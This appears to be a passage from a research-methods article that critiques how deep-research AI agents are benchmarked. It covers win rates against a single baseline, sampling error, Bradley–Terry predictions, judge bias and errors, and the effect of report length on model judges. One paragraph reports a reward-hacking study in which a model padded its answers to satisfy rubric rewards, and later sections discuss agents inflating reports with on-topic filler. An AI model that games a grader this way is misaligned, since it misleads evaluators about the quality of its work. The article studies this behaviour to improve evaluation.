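The surrounding software doesn't always lower coverage either. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 Max, its overall coverage was 36.5% with its provider's web search and 47.9% inside a research framework they had built. The comparison favours the framework because the framework searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which also supplied the facts on the marking lists. Even so, Open Deep Research and Deerflow+ may have lower coverage because of weaknesses in their designs, not because deeper reports necessarily cover less.

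### The verdict on the systems

Wang and colleagues conclude from these win rates that most systems are "deep searchers, not deep researchers", meaning that they collect information but seldom argue from it. This description fits Grok-4 Heavy and the other systems with high coverage and low win rates well. It fits the Claude and Sonar Reasoning models less well, because they left out about half of what the checklists required and so, by this measure, were weak at collection too.

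The paper's heading states the verdict as a fact, but the text below it says only that the results suggest it. When they released the benchmark, Wang and colleagues also wrote that most systems "act more like" deep searchers. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The paper adds that systems that write very long reports, such as o3 Deep Research, often fail to synthesise across sources. The win rates support this only indirectly, because the judges did not have to check whether a report related its sources to one another.

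The paragraph with the verdict also contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues write that Grok-4 Heavy, the best system on coverage, "barely outperforms" the baseline, Open Deep Research, in depth. But in the previous sentence they write that only Deerflow+ and Gemini Deep Research did better than the baseline, and the project page shows that Grok-4 Heavy won only 6.1% of its decided comparisons. The mistake remains in the latest version of the paper. A reader who relied on it would miss the clearest example of the gap between coverage and depth.

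The sentence may be left over from an earlier set of results. Other numbers in the text don't match the paper's results table either. For example, GPT-5's average on the four other measures is 72.7 in the text but 73.1 in the table. The multi-agent family's average is 69.5 in the text, but its four scores in the table average 71.3.

In their slides for ICLR 2026, Wang and colleagues kept the verdict but left out the claim about Grok-4 Heavy. They wrote instead that Gemini Deep Research and o3 Deep Research do not consistently outperform the baseline on depth. That fairly describes Gemini's 55.2%, but o3 Deep Research did much worse than that wording suggests, losing 86.7% of its decided comparisons.

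## What a win rate against one baseline can and cannot show

The win rates of 63.3% for Deerflow+ and 55.2% for Gemini Deep Research come from at most 100 tasks, one opponent and two model judges. Other tasks, opponents or judges would have produced different figures, and for some of the 17 systems the change could be large enough to alter the verdict.

### How much could be luck

If Wang and colleagues had drawn up a different 100 tasks of the same kind, each system would have won a somewhat different share of them. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, the usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

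standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the win rate. For Gemini Deep Research, with p = 0.552 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.050 and the interval runs from about 45% to 65%. This includes 50%, so the results do not show whether Gemini's reports or the baseline's are deeper. At the same win rate, excluding 50% would take about 350 decided comparisons. The interval for Deerflow+ runs from 54% to 73%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its lead over the baseline. But the intervals overlap a lot, and the results don't establish that Deerflow+ is better than Gemini Deep Research.

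These intervals assume there were no ties. Ties reduce n, and if about half of Deerflow+'s comparisons were ties, its interval would also include 50%.

If Wang and colleagues counted the two judges' verdicts separately, as the win rates of 0.5% suggest, n could be as high as 200. But those verdicts would not all be independent, because both judges read the same two reports. A second judge can compensate for the first judge's errors, but not for a task that happens to suit Gemini Deep Research. If ρ is the correlation between the two judges' verdicts on the same pair, 200 verdicts carry about as much information as 200/(1 + ρ) independent ones, or 100 if the judges always agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed in 89.6% of cases. At a win rate of 55%, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.79, or 112 independent verdicts. The interval for Gemini Deep Research would then be 46% to 64%, hardly narrower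 than before.

The public dataset from Wang and colleagues contains 80 questions, so anyone who repeats the test will have slightly less data. For a system with a win rate close to 50%, the confidence interval would extend about 11 points either side.

### What a strong baseline hides

Open Deep Research was one of the three deepest systems in the study, so it was hard to beat. When a much better report beats two poor ones, we learn little about which of the poor ones is better. Manus won 0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 4%, but with only 100 tasks, Manus's true win rate could be as high as nearly 4%, and Gemini's could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

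The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives a way to estimate how two systems would do against each other from their results against a shared opponent. It assigns each system a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

Only the ratios of strengths matter, so the baseline's strength can be set at 1. A system that beats the baseline with probability p then has a strength of p/(1 − p). This is 0.633/0.367, or 1.72, for Deerflow+ and 0.284/0.716, or 0.40, for GPT-5 with web search. The model therefore predicts that Deerflow+ would beat GPT-5 in 1.72/(1.72 + 0.40) of decided comparisons, or about 81%. The plausible range from sampling error alone is 71% to 89%.

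The right-hand column below gives the model's predicted results against a weaker baseline, o3 Deep Research, using the same calculation.

| System | Measured win rate over Open Deep Research | Predicted win rate over o3 Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Deerflow+ | 63.3% | 92% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 55.2% | 89% |
| Open Deep Research | Baseline | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 28.4% | 72% |
| Grok-4 Heavy | 6.1% | 30% |
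| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0% | 21% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2.0% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 3% |

With the weaker baseline, win rates are further apart in the lower half of the table but closer together at the top, where the gap between Deerflow+ and Gemini Deep Research shrinks from eight points to three. A single baseline therefore can't separate systems well across the whole range. The table omits the three systems that won nothing because their strength under the model is zero. That would mean they lose to every other system every time, and 100 tasks can't support that conclusion.

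The number of systems that lose also depends on the choice of baseline. Fifteen systems lost to Open Deep Research, but under the model, the same reports would lose to o3 Deep Research for 11 systems and to Gemini 2.5 Flash for only seven. So the finding that most systems lost depends as much on Open Deep Research as on the systems.

This limits what the win rates can show about synthesis. A system could beat a baseline that merely lists findings 90% of the time without synthesising anything itself, or relate its sources carefully and still lose to a baseline that does so better. The judges' marks would be more direct evidence, but Wang and colleagues report only the win rates. If Grok-4 Heavy averaged close to 0 for critical evaluation, where 0 means passive description, it would be fair to call it a mere collector. An average of 3 against the baseline's 4 could produce the same win rate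 but would justify a much milder verdict.

### When preferences are not transitive

The prediction for Deerflow+ and GPT-5 assumes that each system has a single strength that applies against every opponent. Preferences then have to be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. This can fail even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three systems write reports on three kinds of task, and a judge ranks them like this:

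| Task | Deepest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | A | B | C |
| Literature review | B | C | A |
| Policy evaluation | C | A | B |

Suppose agent A beats agent B on two of three tasks, B beats agent C on two, and C beats A on two. With B as the baseline, A has a win rate of 67% and C has 33%, so A appears much better than C, even though C wins when the two are compared directly. Model judges could add to the problem if the score they give a report depends on which report it is compared with.

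Some human votes suggest this is a practical concern. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform where people enter a question, read reports by two anonymous agents and vote for the better one. In a trial, 17 students and industry researchers compared three agents on 176 questions. Their votes gave Bradley–Terry scores of 1135 for GPT Researcher, 1087 for Perplexity Deep Research and 1000 for Simple DeepResearch, a basic agent built for the project. The organisers also had people vote on four fixed questions to measure agreement.

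On those four questions, GPT Researcher received an average of 89% of the votes against Perplexity, and Perplexity received 69% against Simple DeepResearch. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT Researcher would get about 95% against Simple DeepResearch. It got about 53%. The three agents stayed in the same order, but the lead was much smaller than predicted. Each percentage seems to come from only a handful of votes, and the voters were people judging overall quality, so this result doesn't measure how transitive DeepEval's judges are. It is still a reason to treat the 81% for Deerflow+ over GPT-5 as a rough guess until somebody compares them directly.

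Another result fits the model much better. DeepConsult is a benchmark of business and consulting questions in which OpenAI Deep Research supplies the baseline reports. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Deep Research won 61.3% of its comparisons on this benchmark, tied 31.1% and lost 7.6%. Excluding ties, its win rate was 89%, the same as the model predicts from Wang and colleagues' data for Gemini Deep Research against o3 Deep Research, OpenAI's product at the time. The match is partly coincidence, since the questions and criteria differ, but it suggests that the model has some predictive value for systems that are far apart in performance.

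### Other ways to compare reports

DeepConsult has the same basic design as the depth comparison, but its ties are published, so readers can see how much they matter. If each tie counts as half a win, Gemini's 89% falls to 77%. DeepConsult's four criteria are instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. None is about analysis, so a high win rate there is weaker evidence of synthesis than one on DeepEval.

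The percentages also seem to count each question several times. Zhu and colleagues report 103 questions, but Gemini's three percentages are exact fractions of 408, which is four criteria times 102 questions. Their own system did best when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a win rate of 80% with ties included, but they used only 20 questions for that test to save money. Its percentages are fractions of 240, which is 20 questions times four criteria times three runs. If the verdicts on a question tend to go the same way, the uncertainty is closer to that of 20 results than of 240, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

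A tournament avoids dependence on one opponent. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six search agents play four rounds, pairing agents with similar records as in a Swiss chess tournament. With three matches a round and no repeats, this covers 12 of the 15 possible pairings. Few matches are very one-sided, and the ranking relies less on transitivity than one based on a single baseline. When there are many systems, this format also requires fewer matches than playing every pairing.

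In each match, the model Gemini 3 Pro writes questions from a set of linked web pages and marks both agents' answers against a checklist. If neither agent is far ahead, it writes a harder question about whatever the loser got wrong. The final ranking matched that of Search Arena, a site where people vote blind between two agents' answers, except that the bottom two agents swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.94).

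The gaps between the agents differed greatly between the two rankings, however. Both use Elo points, which are rescaled Bradley–Terry strengths. Human voters put the agents in second to sixth place within 17 points, so the second would beat the sixth only about 52% of the time. In *DR-Arena*, the same five agents were spread over 133 points, so the highest of them would beat the lowest about 68% of the time. Two methods can therefore rank agents in the same order but differ on whether the gaps are large enough to matter.

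Gao and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.63 between Search Arena and LiveResearchBench. This is weak evidence that the two disagree, because it covers only four models, and a random order of four would give a correlation of −0.6 or lower about one time in five. *DR-Arena* is not a better test of synthesis either. Gao and colleagues use "depth" to mean the number of steps needed to identify something, such as a games console described only by its date and designer, and "width" to mean the number of facts to be gathered. An agent that collects facts well should do well on both.

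*DeepResearch Bench*, the set of open-ended report assignments, compares each report with a reference report but keeps the size of the difference. Its method, RACE, covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. A model judge sets weights and detailed criteria for each task, marks both reports and combines the marks into a total S for each. The report's final score, multiplied by 100, is:

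RACE score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the reference. Insight has its own score, so a report can be better than the reference on insight but worse overall. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Gemini Deep Research report on how the richest governments invest, which scored 51.1 for insight but 48.0 overall.

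A RACE score is a report's share of the two reports' combined marks, not its probability of winning, although the formula looks like the Bradley–Terry model. If a report gets 18 points on every task and the reference gets 16, the RACE score is 52.9 (18/34 as a percentage), while the win rate is 100%. RACE measures the margin between two systems rather than how reliably one beats the other, as a win rate does. RACE scores usually stay close to 50, since even a report with twice the reference's marks would score only 66.7. Like a win rate, a RACE score depends on the comparison report, so a score of 50 is evidence of synthesis only if the reference contains some.

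### Judges from the same family

The judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from the same companies as the most successful systems. Deerflow+ and the baseline both run on GPT-5, Gemini Deep Research is Google's, and the next two systems are GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. If models give higher scores to text written by themselves or by related models, this could have helped those systems.

The results rule out a simple version of this explanation, in which belonging to a judge's family is enough to do well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a judge and a contestant, and it won only 0.5% of its comparisons. If that means one win in about 200 verdicts, then as a judge it preferred at most one of its own roughly 100 reports to the baseline. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 won nothing, and o3 Deep Research and o4-mini Deep Research lost heavily. Family bias also isn't needed to explain the Claude models' very low results, because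 Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally badly with a judge from its own family.

A milder bias, such as GPT-5 favouring the baseline it wrote, could still affect close results. But the two judges disagreed in only 10.4% of cases. Even if GPT-5 had wrongly chosen the baseline in all of those, correcting it would raise the average win rate by only about five points. This is small compared with most systems' losses, but large enough to matter for Gemini Deep Research. In that comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro might favour Google's report and GPT-5 the baseline, so the two biases would partly cancel out. Separate win rates for each judge would show whether this happened, but wouldn't reveal a preference that both judges share.

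Other studies offer indirect evidence that judges favour models from their own family modestly at most. *DR-Arena* used a Gemini model as the examiner, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, as it did among human voters. *DeepResearch RewardBench* based its correct answers partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched those answers best on average, at 78.9%, but two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 were only a point behind. Neither study was designed to measure self-preference.

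Deerflow+ raises a different concern because Wang and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark. To stop the original agent from crashing on long searches, they made it compress earlier findings and gave it more control over how much text each of its agents handled. They also added in-text citations. These repairs are sensible, and nothing in their description suggests that they tuned the system to win on depth. But they knew the tasks and the marking criteria, which the developers of the other systems did not, and any choice they made after seeing results could have favoured Deerflow+. Zhu and colleagues are in a similar position, because their group includes the creators of *DeepResearch Bench*, on which they also report a leading result.

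An independent run on new tasks would show whether Deerflow+ keeps its lead. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on that lead, because without Deerflow+, Gemini Deep Research would be the only system ahead of the baseline.

### What judges get wrong

Later work strengthens the case for Wang and colleagues' decision to compare reports rather than score them one at a time. Liu and colleagues collected 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question and tested whether models could identify the best one. They kept only sets in which the reports had similar lengths and fairly close scores, so that the choice was not obvious. Models identified the best report more often when they compared the reports together than when they scored each one separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four.

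A version of Qwen3 picked the better report in 81.3% of pairs when given both together, but in only 52.5% when it scored them separately. The separate scores tended to cluster at a few values, most often 80 and 85 out of 100, which produced ties and reversed rankings. However, changing the order of the reports in a comparison moved accuracy by up to 7 points.

Liu and colleagues then examined 52 wrong verdicts by three models. In 63.5% of them, the judge used criteria that were not in the question's rubric. One question asked how reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, compares for small models with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. One report explained this, while the other did not but had newer references and more concrete benchmark results. All three judges chose the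 second report, preferring better collection to an explanation.

Other errors were less common, with factual mistakes, overlooking missing or invented sources, and favouring length or elaborate structure each accounting for 7.7%. In one case, two judges called a Chinese film's real box-office figure fabricated because they confused a Chinese unit of a hundred million with a billion. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash praised a report for its specific details while noting that its citations might not be real.

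Using judges from different families helps with some of these errors. Most of the factual mistakes came from Qwen3 and most of the preference for structure came from DeepSeek-V3, so the other judges could outvote them. But all three models used the wrong criteria about equally often, and adding more judges would not fix that. This should be less of a problem for DeepEval, because its prompt spells out five dimensions, while Liu and colleagues' judges did not have the rubric. The error rates also depend on the reference answers, which came from other models' rubric scores. People with or working towards doctorates then checked those answers, and initially agreed with one another only 63% of the time.

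*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges agree with people about which of two AI-written medical reviews shows more insight, meaning analytical depth and key findings. Eight graduate students with a background in medicine or biology compared the reviews in 90 pairs. Across all models and settings, the judges matched the students' combined preference 49.8% of the time, about what chance would produce. Giving the judges a rubric lowered average agreement slightly, from 51.6% to 47.6%.

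Inconsistency explains part of this. In 55.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 chose the same position after the two reviews were swapped, so it picked a different review each time. It therefore agreed with the students in one order but not the other, which gives 50% agreement on those pairs. But its overall agreement was only 41.1%. If there were few ties, it agreed with the students on only about 12 of the 40 pairs where it chose the same review in both orders. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position, but it can't correct a judge that consistently uses different criteria from the students.

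These pairs were unusually hard to judge because GPT-5 wrote every review, and in two-thirds of the pairs the same agent produced both reviews with only the search method changed. On the general research reports of *DeepResearch Bench*, which were judged on overall quality, a rubric raised the judges' average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. Chen and colleagues also did not test the two DeepEval judges. Their results are therefore compatible with the high agreement that Wang and colleagues found on pairs where three judges were unanimous, but they suggest that judges are much less reliable when two reports are alike.

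Deerflow+'s win rate over Open Deep Research is probably the most vulnerable to this problem of all the win rates over that baseline, since both systems run on GPT-5 and are likely to write similar reports. A consistent preference among the judges for something other than depth, such as length, could explain the 63.3% win rate, but random errors could not, because they would pull it towards 50%.

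## Why a long report need not contain synthesis

An agent can add a paragraph for every source it reads. If the agent in the four-day-week example found six more studies and gave each one a paragraph, its report would list nine results instead of three and be about three times as long. Each new paragraph takes the same small effort, but relating the studies gets harder because the number of pairs that might conflict rises from three to 36.

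Repetition also makes reports longer. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, observe that agents often rely on a few sources and reuse their content in several sections with slightly different wording. To measure this, they had GPT-4o compare up to 30 pairs of paragraphs in each report and score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap. Of the four commercial systems, Perplexity wrote the shortest reports, averaging 1,245 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and scored 3.71. Gemini wrote the longest, averaging 9,235 tokens, and scored 3.15. OpenAI and Qwen fell between them on both length and repetition.

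Wang and colleagues counted tokens in the LiveResearchBench reports, and many of those tokens come from web addresses rather than prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro cites pages through very long redirect addresses, and o3 Deep Research often gives the same link in the text and again in the bibliography. Open Deep Research and Deerflow+ shorten their links and list each source once, so their reports have lower token counts for the same amount of prose.

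Still, o3 Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports in that study, both longer than the baseline's, but o3 won only 13.3% of its comparisons on depth while Gemini won 55.2%. Length also varied more between systems than between tasks, which suggests that it depends more on the system than on how long an answer the question needs.

Fan and colleagues' scores hint that extra length adds coverage more than insight. OpenAI's reports were 5.6 times as long as Perplexity's. GPT-4o, the judge, gave them 3.57 out of 4 for comprehensiveness, against 3.16 for Perplexity's, but only 3.01 against 2.96 for insightfulness, which means going beyond a compilation of information. Qwen's reports scored highest for insightfulness, at 3.38, and were shorter than OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, because the scores cover only four systems and the judge's quality marks differed from experts'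 by 0.72 points on average.

### When a longer report deserves a higher score

A report that answers all nine items on a checklist usually needs more words than one that answers four, so it may score higher even if the judge is not biased towards length.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the effect of length from the effect of content in short answers marked against a rubric. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six model judges. But the answers came from two families of writers, whose mean scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868) even though one averaged about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520. If the judges had rewarded length itself, the family with longer answers should have scored much higher. More likely, the answers that met more of the criteria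 for a given question were also longer.

Training can teach a model to write longer answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with rubric-based rewards. Longer answers met more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but did no better on those that require something to be absent. The experiment doesn't establish that the rubric caused the growth. However, a developer who rewards an agent for each point it mentions should expect it to mention more points, and any of the extra claims could be wrong.

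Some measures penalise long reports. DeepEval's score for attaching citations to claims depends on the number of uncited claims, regardless of the report's length. A report with one or two uncited claims scores 90, and one with 18 or more scores 10. A long report therefore loses more than a short one with the same proportion of uncited claims. This may partly explain why o3 Deep Research scored 30.9 on this measure, the lowest of all the systems, despite its high coverage.

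### What padding does to a score

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from LiveResearchBench, studied report length in three ways. Ten agents wrote Chinese financial research reports, and two model judges scored each report from 0 to 100 on how much of the analysis typical of expert reports it contained.

The first method was a regression on the reports as the agents wrote them. It allows for some agents scoring higher than others on average, and for some tasks being harder:

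score = agent effect + task effect + β × ln(length)

The slope β was 9.2 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge and 5.7 with GPT-6-luna. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, each doubling of length goes with the same gain, β × ln 2, which is about 6.4 points under DeepSeek (95% interval about 4.1 to 8.7) and about 4.0 under GPT-6-luna. These are large effects, since 6.4 points is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the ten agents under DeepSeek.

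More reading doesn't seem to explain the slope. When the regression also included the number of pages an agent had read, the slope under DeepSeek fell only from 9.2 to 8.6. Some of the slope depends on the judge, because both judges scored the same reports and produced different slopes. DeepSeek's scores tended to exceed GPT-6-luna's by more for agents that wrote more on average (a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents). DeepSeek may score reports higher partly for their length, or GPT-6-luna may miss some of the content of long reports.

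A regression can't show whether longer reports scored higher because of their length or because of what the extra text contained. The second method therefore changed the length directly. *RubricAtlas* lengthened each of 30 reports by 40%, either by adding irrelevant text from another kind of research or by duplicating paragraphs. The table gives the average change in score, with 95% intervals.

| Added text | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
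|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

These changes are relative to a second scoring of the unaltered reports. DeepSeek gave those reports 2.5 points less the second time, so padding would have appeared to lower DeepSeek's scores if the first scoring had been the baseline.

None of the four changes is distinguishable from zero, but with only 30 reports the test can exclude only effects above about 3 points. If length alone produced the slopes, a 40% increase should add 9.2 × ln 1.4, or about 3.1 points, under DeepSeek and 1.9 under GPT-6-luna. Three of the four intervals include the predicted gain. The exception is duplicated text under DeepSeek, where uncertainty in the slope still leaves some doubt. Length alone may therefore still raise scores modestly.

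Deleting text had a much clearer effect. When the team removed the passages that answered one of the rubric's questions, the score for that question fell by a median of 71% with DeepSeek as the judge and 83% with GPT-6-luna. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text hardly changed. The judges were therefore responding at least partly to specific content.

The main limitation is that *RubricAtlas* tested padding that is easy to recognise, such as a passage about an unrelated industry or a paragraph that appears twice. An agent is more likely to pad a report with sentences that are on topic but empty. In the four-day-week report, it might write that the findings "highlight the complex relationship between working time and output", or repeat the 5% gain in different words in the introduction, summary and conclusion. *RubricAtlas* did not test this kind of padding, so its results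 don't show that judges ignore it.

There is evidence that length influences model judges when they assess ordinary chatbot answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test of three model judges on 50 pairs of answers, each with an original and a longer version that added elaboration but no new facts. The judges leaned towards the longer version. They could also recognise real completeness. When given a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, two of them chose the full answer every time and the third did so in 88% of cases. A judge can therefore respond to both substance and filler. Judges may behave differently with research reports, especially if they have a detailed rubric, but Liu and colleagues found that dense tables and figures in such reports often impress judges, who then fail to check whether the data are correct or traceable.

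### Comparing reports of similar length

As its third method, *RubricAtlas* compared only reports of similar length. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score under both judges, but it also wrote the longest reports. Among 1,607 pairs of reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other, GLM-5.3 won 60% of its comparisons, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro won 54% and Claude won 52%. Claude no longer led in these comparisons, although the order of the three is too uncertain to rank GLM first.

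Adjusting for length by regression instead of matching gives a different result, with Claude still first under both judges. Ten agents and 98 shared tasks make 4,410 possible pairs, and matching discards almost two-thirds of them. For an agent that usually writes long reports, the remaining pairs come mainly from tasks on which it wrote unusually little or a rival wrote unusually much, and these tasks may not be typical. Regression uses all the reports but assumes that doubling the length is worth the same to every agent on every task. Because of these limits, neither method gives a definitive length-adjusted ranking.

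### Why other studies find smaller effects

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, found almost no relation between a report's length and its quality. They compared the word counts of 800 reports, written by 16 systems on 50 tasks, with the reports' average quality scores. The ordinary correlation was −0.02 and the rank correlation 0.10. Large effects in opposite directions on different tasks could have cancelled out, so they also calculated a correlation for each task. For 36 of the 50 tasks, the ordinary correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2.

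This is compatible with the slopes in *RubricAtlas*, because a correlation across different systems can hide what happens within each one. Here is an invented example in which each system gains six points by doubling its length:

| System | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 |
| A | 2,000 | 66 |
| B | 2,000 | 54 |
| B | 4,000 | 60 |

Across the four reports, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero, because the system that writes more is also the weaker one. Unlike the regression in *RubricAtlas*, the correlations in *DEER* don't account for such differences between agents. Calculating them separately for each task doesn't correct for these differences, since the same 16 systems appear in every task.

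The two studies also scored different things. *RubricAtlas* counts how many of the required analyses a report contains, and extra text can supply more of them. *DEER* averages scores for request fulfilment, analysis, structure, format and style, and ethics, and there is little reason to expect the last three to improve with length. Its judge, GPT-5.2, also had guidance from a subject expert on each task, which may have made it less likely to score a report higher just for being long. The *DEER* result is good evidence that long reports have no general advantage under its scoring method, but weaker evidence that an individual agent would gain nothing by writing more.

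*DRBench Pro*, by Huang and colleagues, tests how many facts a report covers. Among seven models run in the same research framework, those that wrote longer reports covered more facts, with almost no exceptions. To test whether length explained this, Huang and colleagues reran the models on 24 questions and instructed them to aim for 1,200 words.

| Model | Words before | Words after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
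|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.1% | 34.0% |

Qwen3.8 Max lost 5.8 points when its reports shrank by almost half. The gap between the best and worst models fell from 17 points to 11, so differences in length probably accounted for part of the original gap. But length doesn't explain all the differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5 points when its reports shrank by only 15%, while Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more and covered less. At nearly the same length, Qwen3.8 Max's coverage was still 5 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GLM 5.2 moved into first place, but it also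 exceeded the target by about 300 words. The models repeated their research for the second round, so changes of a point or two may be due to chance.

An agent that shortens a report full of facts has to leave some of them out, so shortening does more than remove padding. The drop for Qwen3.8 Max therefore shows that its longer reports covered more of the facts on Huang and colleagues' lists, which is a real advantage. It doesn't show whether the longer reports related those facts to one another any better.

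A longer report does not necessarily even have better coverage. On a question about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 wrote 2,214 words and covered 29.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 1,372 words and covered 45.5%. GLM had also retrieved more than twice as many pages, but spent part of its effort returning to the same sources and expanding on context.

A judge may also mark down very long reports. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, Gemini's reports came first for clarity and second for both comprehensiveness and insightfulness. Yet they had the lowest mark for overall quality, 2.93, even though Gemini's four separate marks averaged higher than OpenAI's or Perplexity's. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, the judge, may be biased against much longer reports, but they did not test this by shortening any. The low overall mark may also be partly deserved, because Gemini's reports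 were the most repetitive and least coherent among the four systems.

### Length-controlled win rates

When judges compare reports in pairs, a statistical correction can estimate what the win rate would be if both reports were equally long. The method comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline's. Developers could raise their win rate on it simply by making answers longer, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

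probability of a win = σ(model effect + instruction effect + φ × length difference)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability, and φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability of winning with the length difference set to zero. On AlpacaEval, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

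The correction doesn't completely remove the influence of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length specified in its instructions.

For research reports, the greater risk is that the correction removes too much. Suppose an agent's reports are twice as long as the baseline's and win 70% of the time, and the regression finds that doubling the length adds 0.6 to z. A win rate of 70% corresponds to z = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.25, a corrected win rate of 56%. That figure is fairer if the extra text is filler that judges like. But if the extra text explains why the sources disagree, the correction removes credit for the synthesis that the comparison should measure. The lengths and verdicts could be identical in both cases, and the regression would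 then make the same correction.

Of the two paragraphs about the four-day week, the one that synthesises has about 80 words and the one that lists results has about 40. Most of the difference is the explanation of why the studies disagree, so a correction that penalises the extra words would reduce the better paragraph's lead mainly because it includes that explanation. Comparing only reports of equal length has a similar problem, because it excludes an agent's longer reports even when the extra length is justified.

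Wang and colleagues did not correct the LiveResearchBench win rates for length. A correction would probably not change the verdict on o3 Deep Research. Its long reports usually lost, so if the judges favoured length, its corrected win rate would be even lower. Only a strong bias against long reports could have hidden a good result. A correction would matter more for Gemini Deep Research, since one as large as in the invented example would lower its win rate from 55% to about 40%. Whether the lower figure would be fairer depends on what the extra pages contain, and someone would have to read them to find out.

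## Testing synthesis with the evidence held fixed

A report can be shallow because the agent found poor sources or because it found good ones and did little with them. If the agent in the four-day-week example never finds the randomised trial, it can't discover that the 5% gain disappears when researchers choose the firms at random, however well it reasons. Its report may look much like one by an agent that read the trial and ignored its design.

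Most tests of research agents can't separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it, because the agents find their own sources. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to compile tables comparing scientific papers. The best agent, OpenAI Deep Research, filled 30.1% of the cells correctly and scored 18.6% on whole rows. The score for a missed cell is the same whether the agent never found the paper or misread it.

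A fixed-evidence test removes the first cause by giving every system the same question and sources. In the formula r = f(q, D), the question q and the evidence D are fixed, so differences between the reports must come from f, the model and the way it writes. Researchers often take D from a published review, whose authors have already picked the relevant sources, and use the review's synthesis of those sources as the answer key.

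### Writing a survey from its own bibliography

*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds 96 tasks from published literature surveys, most of them in computer science. The model receives the papers in a survey's bibliography and a request that the survey would answer, and must write its own survey. The request also prescribes some of the structure, such as a table listing each dataset's size and the source of its questions and answers. Without such instructions, two good surveys could organise the same papers so differently that no checklist would fit both.

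A model judge checks each report against about 200 points from the original survey, of which 128 on average concern general content and 72 the prescribed structure. A point earns 1 if the report gets it right, 0 if the report leaves it out and −1 if the report gets it wrong. The points come in groups, and each group has a threshold θ above which extra points earn nothing. If S is the sum of the marks in a group:

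group score = min(1, S / θ)

If a group lists ten methods and has a threshold of eight, a report that describes seven correctly, gets one wrong and omits two has S = 7 − 1 = 6 and scores 6/8, or 75%. A report that describes six correctly and omits four also scores 75%. One that describes any eight correctly and makes no mistakes gets full marks, because a good survey need not mention everything. Below the threshold, including a doubtful method raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores.

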